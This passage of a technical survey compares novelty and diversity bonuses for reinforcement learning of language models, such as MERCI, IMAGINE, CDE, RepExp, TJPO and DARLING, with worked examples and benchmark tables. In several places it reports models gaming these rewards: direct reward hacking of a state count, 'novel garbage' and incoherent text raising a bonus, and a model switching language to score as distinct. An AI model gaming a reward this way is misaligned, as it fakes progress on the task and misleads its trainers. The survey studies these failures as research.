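where p is the share of machines that lead to the right answer. If p is one in a million and ρ is 90%, the first term is still about 100,000. Counting answers therefore helps only as far as the model can recognise different routes to the same wrong answer, and very rare solutions can still take a long time to find.

### Counting reasoning states with coin flips

Counting answers also works only for problems with short answers that a program can compare, and it treats two rollouts as identical if they reach the same wrong answer by different methods. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced MERCI, a method that counts states inside the reasoning instead. Exact counts would nearly always be 1, so MERCI uses approximate counts from a Coin-Flipping Network, which Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris developed in 2023 for simpler agents.

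Each time the language model passes through a state, the method flips a coin, records +1 for heads or −1 for tails, and trains a network to predict the result from the state. Because the flips are random, the network can do no better than predict the average of the flips so far. After one visit that average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After more visits, heads and tails begin to cancel out. With four visits, the possibilities are:

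| Heads out of four | Probability | Average flip | Square of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 1/8 | −1 or +1 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 1/2 | −0.5 or +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |

The expected square is 1/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.25 = 1/4. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n, so the square of the network's output estimates the inverse of the count. One coin gives a very noisy estimate, so MERCI flips 20 coins at each visit and averages the squares. The prediction error in Random Network Distillation has no such exact relation to a count.

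The network takes as input the internal representation of the text from a separate copy of the language model, and it tends to give similar representations similar counts. Before reinforcement learning starts, MERCI trains the network on rollouts from the untrained model, so that common phrases already have high counts. It then keeps updating the network throughout training.

MERCI also combines the estimates for a whole rollout into one bonus. It treats the inverse count at each state as a variance, meaning the uncertainty about the reward there. It adds these variances before taking the square root, because the variances of independent quantities add up to the variance of their sum. If 100 states each have a variance of 1, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 100, or 10. Adding the square roots instead would give 100, which is ten times too high, and the error grows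 with rollout length. MERCI also divides the summed variance by the rollout's length before taking the root, so a rollout doesn't get a larger bonus just for being long.

Novelty is only loosely linked to uncertainty here. With a verifiable reward, every token before the last is certain to receive no reward, however new it is. Zhang and colleagues use novelty as a practical substitute for uncertainty, so the main evidence for MERCI is its results.

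### Filtering and capping the bonus

Rare text is not always useful. In early tests, the network gave high values to new lines of reasoning and specialised mathematical terms, but also to Python code that the model could not run. MERCI keeps only the 30% of tokens with the highest values in each mathematics rollout, then discards isolated ones because a new idea usually takes several words. It also filters out material unrelated to the problem, such as code, meaningless repetition and rare characters. Without this last filter, the average success rate was 38.9%, below the 40.5% for GRPO with no bonus.

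Of the remaining bonuses, MERCI uses only those above their group's average. It multiplies them by a weight of up to 0.4 and adds them to A, the advantage from correctness. It then caps the total at 1.5A if A is positive and 0.5A if A is negative.

In a group of four rollouts with one correct, one of the wrong rollouts might be by far the most novel. Without the cap, its advantage would rise from −0.58 to +0.12, and training would encourage a wrong solution. The cap holds it at −0.29, so training still discourages the solution, but half as strongly.

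The cap also removes the bonus when correctness gives no signal. If every rollout in a group is wrong, A is zero, so the cap is zero and MERCI adds nothing. The answer-count bonus, by contrast, still rewards new answers on these problems. MERCI can help with them only indirectly, through what the model learns from other problems.

### What MERCI changed

Zhang and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on six benchmarks. They added MERCI both to GRPO and to the improved version of it from the *DAPO* team:

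| Training | Average pass@k | Average success rate (mean@k) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.8% | 40.5% |
| GRPO with MERCI | 67.4% | 42.2% |
| DAPO | 66.9% | 42.2% |
| DAPO with MERCI | 69.0% | 44.9% |

(The six pass@k scores listed for GRPO actually average 65.2%.) The largest single gain was on AIME 2025, where MERCI raised GRPO's pass@256 from 50% to 60%, or by three of the exam's 30 problems. On AIME 2024, the gain was one problem. GRPO's pass@k did not improve on the other four benchmarks combined, so its whole gain in coverage comes from four AIME problems. The evidence that MERCI raises the success rate is stronger, because the rate rose on all six benchmarks with both training methods.

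The comparison also stops at 120 steps of GRPO training because pass@k falls sharply after that. When the researchers continued GRPO without MERCI to step 260, its average pass@k dropped to 61.6%. They did not include a MERCI run of that length, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus prevents the decline.

The researchers also trained a different model to turn questions into database queries, using the Bird dataset for training and Spider for testing. Before training, the model solved 94.6% of the Spider questions within 16 attempts. GRPO reduced this to 82.9%, and adding MERCI raised it to 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the coverage lost with GRPO. The best trained model, DAPO with MERCI, reached 88.5%. Training still helped users who see only one answer, since single-answer accuracy rose from 69.0% to 78.0% using GRPO with MERCI.

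Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, retested MERCI on newer models and exams. (The two papers share a lead author.) The table shows average success rates on five mathematics competitions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| DAPO with an entropy-based bonus | 23.9% | 53.4% |
| DAPO with a bonus based on Random Network Distillation | 21.8% | 53.1% |
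| DAPO with MERCI | 23.5% | 53.8% |

MERCI again added about two points. But a bonus based on the model's uncertainty about its next token, which needs no record of past rollouts, did slightly better than MERCI on one model and slightly worse on the other. These results support MERCI as an improvement over training on correctness alone, but they don't show that its record of past reasoning causes the improvement.

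### Using counts to choose what to explore

The main proposal in the 2026 paper uses coin-flip counts without rewarding novelty. It applies them to Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and repeatedly picks a branch to extend. The standard rule picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(log(N + 1) / n)

where Q is how well attempts through that branch have done, N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c sets how much exploration matters. The rule favours branches with few visits.

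In language model search, a reworded version of an old idea wrongly counts as a new branch. In one example, the search had already explored a substitution method eight times. It then produced one branch that reworded this method and another that used a different method. Both had one visit, so the standard rule treated them as equally unexplored. If every bad option comes in m equivalent wordings, the search wastes about m times as much effort on bad options in the long run as it would if those wordings shared one count.

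Zhang, Zhou and colleagues replace n with a learned count that similar branches share. For each mathematics problem, the search produces up to 12 rollouts, and the model trains on the eight that pass through the least familiar states. The advantage depends only on how well the rollouts did. Compared with standard tree search, using the learned counts in both training and testing raised the average success rate from 27.8% to 32.8% for one model and from 62.1% to 66.5% for the other. Most of the benefit requires a search at test time. When the trained models answered without one, the gains were only 1.9 and 0.7 points.

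The researchers also checked whether the learned counts follow the meaning of the reasoning, which matters for MERCI too. Training the counter on one branch raised the counts of other branches with the same reasoning pattern by 5.5% and lowered the counts of branches with a different pattern by 3.2%. Branches with similar counts also tended to have similar meanings, but the correlation was only 0.25 to 0.36. The counts partly reflect meaning, but a model could still earn novelty bonuses partly through unusual wording.

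### Counting within a single attempt

Two other methods from 2026 also use counts, but they restart the count with each rollout. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) want a model to try more ideas within one chain of reasoning. They define a state as the last ten tokens and count how many different states appear in a single rollout. They contrast this with ordinary count bonuses, which add up visits across training.

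Rewarding that count directly led to reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to raise the number without reasoning better. The count also has a correlation above 0.96 with length. The researchers therefore penalise wrong answers that fall short of a target length and rollouts that repeat the same ten tokens too often. A wrong answer that is 3,000 tokens too short loses 0.1. The two penalties raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.4% to 53.8% for a model with 4 billion parameters. Much of what the method rewards is persistence, so the result is weak evidence on whether novelty helps.

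*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that take many actions in a row, in a text-based household game and a simulated online shop. Such agents often repeat an impossible action until they run out of steps. The method penalises any action that produces a message the agent has already seen in the same episode. In the simplest case, every impossible action produces the same error message, so the penalty applies to all of them after the first. The agent can't avoid the penalty just by rephrasing a command, because the environment writes the messages. Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates than recent alternatives, and fewer invalid and repeated actions.

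### Which rollout gets the credit

The answer counts and MERCI's network persist throughout training, but each bonus is used only to compute the advantages for the group in which the model received it.

Suppose a model gives a new answer at one step and repeats it at the next. Under the plain answer-count bonus, the first rollout earns 1 and the second earns 0.71. The second would have earned 1 if the first had not given that answer, so the first rollout reduced the second's bonus by 0.29. A return that continued across rollouts would subtract this loss from the first rollout's credit, and training could then favour delaying some new answers. Neither method uses such a return, so the model gets no reward for increasing later bonuses, even though earlier rollouts affect them.

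In tree search, later rollouts continue from text that earlier ones wrote, and an early step's credit is the average result of all the rollouts that pass through it. These rollouts are alternative endings to one attempt at one problem, so an action still gets credit only for where it might lead within that attempt. For the household and shopping agents, the return includes penalties from later turns, so an action can lose credit for starting a loop. Both the return and the record of messages end with the episode.

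## Bonuses from prediction error, surprise and internal representations

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to count whole responses. They checked which side of several random planes the model's internal representation of each response fell on, and treated responses with the same pattern of sides as identical. Most responses had the same pattern or a neighbouring one, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

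Three methods from 2025 measure novelty without counts. The first uses the error of a small network, the second uses how low a probability the model assigns to its own response, and the third uses how far the response's internal representation is from others.

### Prediction error on whole responses

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adapts Random Network Distillation (RND) to language models. The method is called IMAGINE (i-MENTOR in an earlier version). As in the game-playing agents, a predictor network learns to copy the output of a frozen random network, and the predictor's error is the bonus.

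Gao and colleagues found that the obvious adaptation, treating every prefix of a response as a state, severely hurt performance. For example, five responses of 253, 416, 515, 549 and 701 tokens contain 2,434 prefixes, and the predictor must train on all of them. Every response contains short prefixes, so those of up to 253 tokens make up 52% of the inputs. Prefixes longer than 549 tokens come only from the longest response and make up 6%. The predictor therefore trains on little long text, so its error there stays high, and the model can earn a larger novelty bonus by writing more.

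IMAGINE instead gives the networks the question and the complete response as a single input, so the five responses yield five inputs, whatever their length. The networks are small, with layers of 16, 8 and 1 units, and they don't use the language model's representations, so they get little information about what the text means.

Gao and colleagues give the novelty bonus only to wrong answers. They argue that rewarding novelty in correct answers encourages exploration where the model needs it least and makes training on those answers less stable. The bonus also becomes rarer as the model improves and gives fewer wrong answers.

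IMAGINE adds the bonus after computing the advantage, so the bonus never lowers any rollout's advantage. Normalising the reward and bonus together can penalise a correct answer. Suppose that four of five rollouts are correct and get a reward of 1, and that correct rollouts could earn a bonus too. Three of them get 0.5 for novelty, while the fourth uses a familiar method and gets no bonus, and neither does the wrong one. The totals are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1.1. The familiar correct solution is now below average, so its advantage drops from +0.5 to −0.17 and training discourages it.

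The bonus can, however, make wrong answers more likely. When one rollout in five is correct, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5, which a full bonus of 0.5 cancels. When all five are wrong, the bonus is the only signal, so training encourages every rollout that earns one. MERCI adds no bonus in that case.

IMAGINE rescales the errors within each batch so that the most novel response scores 0.5 and the least novel scores 0. It then multiplies these scores by 40/(40 + n), where n grows during training. In the original RND, the bonus fades as the predictor learns. Rescaling weakens this effect, because the most novel response in a batch scores 0.5 before the decay, however familiar the whole batch has become. If n counts training steps, the decay halves the bonus by step 40 and reduces it to 14% of its initial strength by the end of a 250-step run.

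Gao and colleagues tested IMAGINE on a model with 3 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and Countdown asks the model to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on the numbers it is given. These are average accuracies over five runs:

| Task | PPO | PPO with IMAGINE | GRPO | GRPO with IMAGINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.5% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Countdown, three or four numbers | 55.3% | 59.2% | 67.1% | 71.3% |
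| Countdown, four numbers | 33.1% | 38.1% | 38.7% | 47.4% |

PPO is Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method with a second network. The gains are larger on harder tasks. The 22.23% improvement on AIME 2024 reported in the paper's abstract is relative. The success rate rose from 30% to 36.67%, or from 9 of the exam's 30 problems to 11. Neither model solved more problems in eight attempts than in one, which suggests that each gave nearly the same answers every time. So on this exam, the bonus improved accuracy without making the model's attempts noticeably more varied.

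The design choices also made only a small difference. On the easier Countdown task, the whole-response bonus alone raised accuracy from 67.1% to 69.4%. Restricting it to wrong answers raised accuracy to 70.7%, and adding it after the advantage raised it to 71.3%. Each of the last two gains is smaller than the variation between runs, about two points. On the harder version, DAPO without a novelty bonus reached 46.9%, almost as much as GRPO with IMAGINE, and adding IMAGINE to DAPO raised accuracy to 49.2%. In the later comparison with MERCI, an RND bonus added about a point at most.

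Treating a response as one input removes one incentive to write more, but IMAGINE's responses still became longer than GRPO's. Gao and colleagues attribute this to more complex reasoning. It may also be because IMAGINE gives its bonus only to wrong answers, which tend to be longer since a model usually stops once it finds a solution. The method has no filter for incoherent text and relies on the bonus being small and shrinking. As evidence of variety, the researchers show that the predictor's error fell more slowly with IMAGINE than without it. But the bonus rewards that same error, so unusual nonsense could also make it fall more slowly.

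### Surprise at the model's own words

After the hashing experiment failed, Dai and colleagues used the model's own probabilities. Their method is Curiosity-Driven Exploration, or CDE. For a response o of T tokens to a question q, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(o_t | q, o_<t)

where π is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. B is the average surprise per token, or the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity. If the model gave every token a probability of 95%, B is 0.05; at 50%, it is 0.69. Because B is an average, a response doesn't earn more just for being longer.

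The bonus enters the reward with a cap:

new reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

The correctness reward r is +1 or −1. Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1, so the bonus can add at most a third of a point, and they lower the weight ω during training. With ω at 1, the rewards look like this:

| Response | Probability of each token | B | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
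| Correct and unsure | 80% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| Wrong and confident | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Wrong and unsure | 80% | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.78 |
| Wrong and incoherent | 10% | 2.30 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

Unfamiliar solutions that work get the most reward, and confident mistakes get the least. Dai and colleagues prove a version of this for a single idealised update. Among correct responses, the more surprising ones gain more probability relative to the others, and among wrong ones, the more confident ones lose more. An entropy bonus can't make this distinction, because it depends on the whole list of possible next tokens and is the same whichever one the model picks. (Averaged over many samples, surprise and entropy are the same quantity. The difference is in which rollouts get the credit.)

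A model could exploit the bonus by writing improbable nonsense, a concern Yang and colleagues raise about such methods in their survey. If a response has 100 tokens with a probability of 95% each, adding five tokens with a probability of one in a million each raises B from 0.05 to 0.71, more than twice the value needed to reach the cap. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar curiosity reward and subtracts a penalty so that a few extremely unlikely tokens don't dominate it.

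Once the bonus reaches the cap, more incoherence adds nothing to it, and a wrong answer's reward stays negative. But GRPO compares rewards within the group, so an answer with a negative reward can still have a positive advantage. If three confident wrong answers get −0.95 and an incoherent one gets −0.67, the incoherent one has an advantage of +1.73, and training encourages it.

### Disagreement between value estimates

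CDE has a second bonus for PPO, which trains a value network to predict the reward from a partly written response. Dai and colleagues give this network several output heads and train each on its own sample of the data. The bonus for a token is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions after that token. If four heads predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonus is 0.22 before weighting; if they all predict 0.5, it is zero. The bonus is capped at a third of the size of the token's ordinary advantage, so with a weight of 1 or less it can't make a negative advantage positive.

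The heads should agree on familiar text and disagree elsewhere, which would make their disagreement a substitute for a count. In the experiments, average disagreement did fall during training, and it was lower on the training problems than on two other sets. Dai and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, the bonus approaches a constant times a standard count-like bonus. The constant contains the factor

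√((1 − ζ)/ζ)

where ζ is the share of the data each head sees. If every head sees all the data, ζ is 1 and the factor is zero, so the theory predicts no bonus at all. But the researchers trained their two-head and four-head models this way, and four heads did about as well at ζ = 1 as at ζ = 0.5. Some of the useful disagreement must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from the heads' different starting weights.

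The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average success rate | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2% | 41.9% | 39.2% |
| GRPO with surprise bonus | 50.6% | 48.5% | 42.5% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| PPO with surprise bonus | 47.7% | 37.6% | 33.5% |
| PPO with 4 heads | 48.5% | 35.5% | 45.5% |
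| PPO with 16 heads | 48.6% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

Both bonuses raised the average by one to two and a half points, though their effect on pass@16 varied a lot from exam to exam. The surprise bonus also had to be reduced during training. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2% and pass@16 fell on all three competition benchmarks. The best schedule kept the weight high at first, then dropped it abruptly. The 50.6% figure is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the schedule that did best on these same benchmarks.

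CDE also affected how well the model's confidence tracked its accuracy. Early in ordinary GRPO training, correct responses were less surprising to the model than wrong ones. This gap gradually disappeared, which Dai and colleagues call calibration collapse. The gap persisted with the surprise bonus, as one would expect if the bonus suppresses confident mistakes. This matters for systems that generate several answers and choose the one the model is most confident in.

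### Elliptical bonuses from hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, return to the internal representations that had defeated hashing. Instead of sorting responses into boxes, their method, RepExp, measures how well earlier responses cover the direction in which a new one points. If h is the new response's list of numbers and h_1, h_2, … are the earlier ones, the elliptical bonus is

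bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + h_1h_1ᵀ + h_2h_2ᵀ + …

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that keeps Σ invertible. The formula comes from linear regression, and its value is large where a model fitted to the earlier points would be uncertain in its predictions.

In two dimensions, suppose λ is 1 and there are three earlier responses, all at (1, 0). Each adds 1 to the top-left entry of Σ, which becomes 4, while the bottom-right entry stays at 1. The bonus for a new response at (x, y) is then

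x²/4 + y²

A fourth response at (1, 0) gets 0.25. A response in an untried direction, (0, 1), gets 1, and one halfway between, at (0.71, 0.71), gets about 0.63. Points with equal bonuses form an ellipse, hence the name. After n responses at (1, 0), the next one there gets 1/(n + 1), so in a single direction the formula acts much like a count. Its advantage over a count is that each response also lowers the bonus for similar ones.

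In RepExp, h is the average of the model's final-layer hidden states over the response. Averaging made the search more than twice as efficient as using only the last token's state. RepExp also randomly reduces h to a manageable length and subtracts the mean h of the responses being compared, so that features they all share don't affect the comparison.

### Choosing which answers to check

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without training. For most tasks they sampled 6,400 responses to each question and picked one at random. They then repeatedly picked the response with the largest bonus relative to those already picked, and counted how many a checker had to examine before finding a correct one.

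For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this improved the efficiency of checking by over 50% compared with random picking on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming problems and an arithmetic puzzle. The gain was largest on the hardest questions. Weak models sometimes did worse than with random picking, presumably because their representations contain less information about the reasoning. RepExp also failed to help when the researchers sampled responses at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. They suspect that incoherent responses looked novel without being more likely to be correct.

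This procedure reduces the number of responses that need checking, but the model must still generate all 6,400 first. It is most useful where checks are expensive. In a preliminary test on protein design, RepExp needed an average of 6.7 checks to find a plausible sequence, compared with 240.3 for random selection, although the test used software predictions in place of laboratory work. Tuyls and colleagues also used the bonus to steer the model as it writes. On hard mathematics problems, this beat ordinary sampling only after more than 500 attempts.

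### Using the bonus in training

For reinforcement learning, RepExp computes Σ from the eight rollouts in a group and gives each rollout a bonus between 0 and 1. It multiplies this bonus by 0.01 and adds the result to the correctness reward before GRPO normalises the total.

A weight of 0.01 makes the bonus nearly negligible in a group with both correct and wrong answers. But if all the answers are correct, their rewards differ only in the bonuses, and normalisation magnifies those differences however small the weight, just as it would magnify a count bonus in an all-wrong group. RepExp therefore appears to have much of its effect on problems the model has just solved every time, by favouring the less common solutions. Tuyls and colleagues removed the bonus from all-wrong groups because they found that it hurt performance.

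That exception is the main protection against rewarding rubbish. The hidden states also come from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't earn the bonus by changing its representations instead of its text. Running this copy makes each training step take about 1.37 times as long. The length of the text doesn't directly affect the bonus, because h is an average.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and averaged results over three runs. As in earlier studies, ordinary GRPO did worse than the untrained model at large k. RepExp matched or improved on the untrained model's pass@k at large k, with only small losses at small k. On AIME 2024, RepExp's pass@80 matched GRPO's pass@256. Another method, which gives more reward to improbable correct answers, did slightly better than RepExp on AIME 2024 for k up to 64 and worse for larger k. The researchers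 used the same 30 AIME problems to choose when to stop training and to report results, so the AIME scores of all the trained models are probably somewhat inflated.

The original model assigned higher probability to the GRPO-trained model's responses than to its own, but lower probability to the RepExp-trained model's. Together with RepExp's better pass@k, this is reasonable evidence that RepExp moved the model towards solutions it would rarely have written before.

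### What happened when others tried these bonuses

A comparison by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Guided-RLVR*, 2026) casts doubt on how general the effect is. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems using GRPO, with and without RepExp. They then measured how much the wording varied between responses to a problem, and the share of each response's equations that appeared in no other response. RepExp scored below plain GRPO on both measures, with either 8 or 128 sampled responses. The researchers were testing their own method against RepExp, and neither measure captures coverage of problems. Still, variety among hidden states evidently does not always produce variety in the written mathematics.

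In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) found a more serious problem with prediction error. They trained RND predictors on hidden states from several layers of the language model. When they gave the bonus to all rollouts, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage". They then limited the bonus to correct rollouts, the reverse of IMAGINE's rule.

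Adding a novelty bonus directly to DAPO made answers and wording more varied but slightly lowered mathematics scores. The model also did worse on tests of general abilities than it had before training. Punjwani and Goldblum attribute this to the correctness reward covering so few abilities. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still solve equations, so the reward would not detect or repair the loss. The experiments with IMAGINE, CDE and RepExp measured success mainly on mathematics and similar puzzles, so they would have missed such damage.

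They train two models, an explorer that receives the novelty bonus and a student that does not. The researchers keep only explorer solutions that are correct, finish within a length limit and contain no repetition loops, then take the shortest of these for each problem. In each round, the student learns to imitate at most 500 of the selected solutions and then trains on correctness alone. At the same training budget, students beat DAPO on both pass@1 and pass@64, and they also beat a DAPO run four times as long. The filter deals with incoherence and length more directly than a cap does, because it removes the explorer's incoherent and overlong solutions before the student imitates them.

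Filtering by correctness requires an automatic check. For tasks without one, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a written marking scheme instead and includes RepExp as an optional bonus. Tuyls and colleagues had listed exploration without verifiable rewards as an open problem, because a model has more room to exploit its score in that setting.

### Which record each bonus uses, and which tokens get the credit

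The novelty record is a trained network in IMAGINE, the model itself in CDE's surprise bonus, and the current group in RepExp's training. None of the bonuses reaches past the end of a rollout:

| Bonus | Novelty record | How long it lasts | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | Predictor network | All of training | The whole rollout with GRPO, only its last token with PPO |
| CDE, surprise | The model in training | Changes with every update | The whole rollout |
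| CDE, value heads | Value network | All of training | The token just before the disagreement |
| RepExp, training | Hidden states of the group | One group | The whole rollout |
| RepExp, selection | Responses already chosen | One question | Nothing, since no model is learning |

With PPO, two of these bonuses don't pass credit between tokens in the same rollout, let alone between rollouts. CDE adds the disagreement bonus to a token's advantage after PPO has added up the later rewards, so an early token gets no credit for leading to uncertain text further on.

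When training discourages an answer, the model gives it a lower probability, so it becomes surprising again. CDE bases its bonus on the model's own probabilities, so it can give a large bonus to an answer the model has already tried and abandoned, whereas a count would still mark that answer as familiar. RepExp's record is even shorter-lived, so the same eight approaches could earn the same bonuses at every step, as with the batch penalty on repeated answers. The formula also works with a longer record. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an elliptical bonus whose record covers past comparisons between responses.

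In all the training methods, earlier rollouts affect later ones only by changing the networks' weights. With IMAGINE, as with answer counts, a novel response lowers later bonuses for similar responses but is not penalized for doing so. The explorer and student are more closely connected, because the student trains on the explorer's solutions and the next round's explorers start from the student. An explorer's reward still depends only on the rollout it has just produced, not on what the student does later.

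## Rewards for differing from other attempts in the same group

GRPO already samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, so a rollout's novelty can be measured against its group without keeping a separate record. RepExp does this during training, as does the batch penalty of Song and colleagues. Several other methods from 2025 and 2026 also reward a rollout for differing from the rest of its group, but they define and reward that difference in different ways.

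### Why a shared bonus cancels out

The obvious design, adding a group's diversity score to every rollout's reward, has no effect under GRPO. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that subtracting the group's mean removes anything that all its rollouts share. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for a language model that scores reasoning. If the model gives every rollout in a group the same score, that score can't change how the rollouts rank.

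Suppose three rollouts of a household task get rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The first and third take the same route, and the second takes a different one. If the distance between two routes is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't, the average over the three pairs is 0.67. Adding 0.67 to every reward leaves the advantages as they were, so each rollout needs a credit of its own:

| Rollout | Route | Reward | Reward with shared bonus | Advantage with or without shared bonus | Own credit | Advantage with own credit |
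|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1.67 | +0.71 | 0.5 | +0.49 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1.67 | +0.71 | 1 | +1.13 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.67 | −1.41 | 0.5 | −1.63 |

The credit in the table is a rollout's average distance from the others in its group:

c_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ d(z_i, z_j), summed over every other rollout j

Here G is the group size, z_i is a list of numbers describing rollout i, and d is the distance between two such lists. In their method, TJPO, Fu and colleagues standardise these credits within the group, multiply them by a weight (0.3 in the table) and add them to the advantages. They show that the result is the same as measuring how much removing each rollout changes the group's diversity.

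Average distance can be higher for a group with duplicates than for one in which every rollout is different. If four rollouts lie on a line from 0 to 1, the average distance is 0.67 when two sit at each end, but only 0.56 when they are evenly spaced. TJPO's second version uses the determinant of the matrix of similarities between rollouts. For two rollouts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 if they have nothing in common and 0 if they are identical. In a larger group, a single pair of duplicates makes the determinant 0. A rollout's credit is the group's determinant divided by the determinant without that rollout.

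This second version may have made little difference in practice. When a group's determinant is below 10⁻¹⁰, TJPO uses average pairwise dissimilarity instead. The scores Fu and colleagues report for their trained agents correspond to determinants of roughly 10⁻²² to 10⁻¹⁷ in a group of eight. Unless rollouts were far more varied in training than in testing, the agents probably trained mostly on average pairwise dissimilarity.

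### Varied behaviour in agents

Fu and colleagues tested TJPO on ALFWorld, a text-based household game, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The designer chooses which behaviour should vary. For ALFWorld, one description lists how often the agent used each of 15 types of action, such as opening or heating something, and another lists how often it went to each location. The baseline is GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation in different rollouts. These are the ALFWorld results with average distance as the credit, where variety covers successful rollouts only:

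| Training | Success rate | Variety of actions | Variety of locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 91.6% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| TJPO, rewarding varied actions | 86.8% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| TJPO, rewarding varied locations | 90.5% | 0.060 | 0.132 |

Each version increased the kind of variety it rewarded more than any other kind. Penalising repeated words at test time, with no further training, barely changed either measure. In Sokoban, variety of movement rose about fivefold.

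When the task was to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the GiGPO agent took the same route in seven of eight rollouts. The TJPO agent took three different routes in its eight, including a shorter one that went straight to the toilet, where there was also a spray bottle. All sixteen rollouts succeeded.

Such alternatives matter when something blocks the usual solution. The researchers picked 15 tasks that the agent could solve using objects from either of two kinds of location, then forbade one kind or made it unavailable. TJPO succeeded 85% of the time in both cases, compared with 77% for GiGPO when the user forbade a location and 78% when the location was unavailable. On the unmodified tasks, TJPO succeeded 98% of the time and GiGPO 99%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because these tasks suit TJPO well and each figure comes from a single training run.

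TJPO also gives credit to failed rollouts. Suppose only one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, and one of the failures takes a different route from the other seven, which all take the same one. If we ignore GiGPO's comparison of individual actions, the unusual failure's advantage rises from −0.38 to +0.42, so training encourages it.

### Grouping responses by meaning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method developed mainly at Meta. DARLING uses a trained classifier to predict whether two responses to the same prompt mean the same thing, and it groups those that match. A response's diversity score is the share of the other responses that fall outside its group. For example, if two of four programming jokes play on the double meaning of "bug", each matches one of the other three jokes and differs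 from two, so it scores 0.67. The remaining two jokes match no others and score 1.

DARLING multiplies this score by the quality reward:

new reward = quality × diversity

In mathematics, where quality is 1 or 0, a wrong answer therefore gets no reward for being unusual. But the more rollouts in a group give the same correct solution, the less training reinforces it. If seven of eight rollouts give the same correct solution and one is wrong, each correct one has a diversity score of 1/7. Its reward is 0.02 above the group's average, compared with 0.125 if correctness alone counted. If all eight give the same correct solution, every reward is zero.

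For writing and general requests, Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 user prompts, with another model scoring quality. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge, GPT-4o, prefers a model's responses to a reference model's, and NoveltyBench counts how many different responses a model gives to the same prompt:

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
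| 8 billion parameters | Before this training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters | Before this training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING doesn't divide by the standard deviation either, because that division magnifies small, noisy differences in quality scores. For the smaller model, this change alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in win rate over GRPO, but almost none of the gain in variety. The classifier DARLING trains against learned from the same human judgements as the one NoveltyBench uses for scoring, so NoveltyBench is not an independent test of variety.

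In one example of increased variety, the researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter model four times where to shop for a leather wallet, requesting just one suggestion and no reasoning. Before training, it said Amazon every time. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, but it also justified each choice at length, despite being asked not to.

The mathematics results are better evidence, because pass@k doesn't depend on the classifier. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached a pass@1 of 26.9% with DARLING, compared with 23.4% with GRPO, and a pass@128 of 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points.

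Li and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. Writing quality held up, but the smaller model gave only 3.59 distinct responses. In mathematics, pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's score. The model often earned the bonus by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was.

### Comparing wording and formulas

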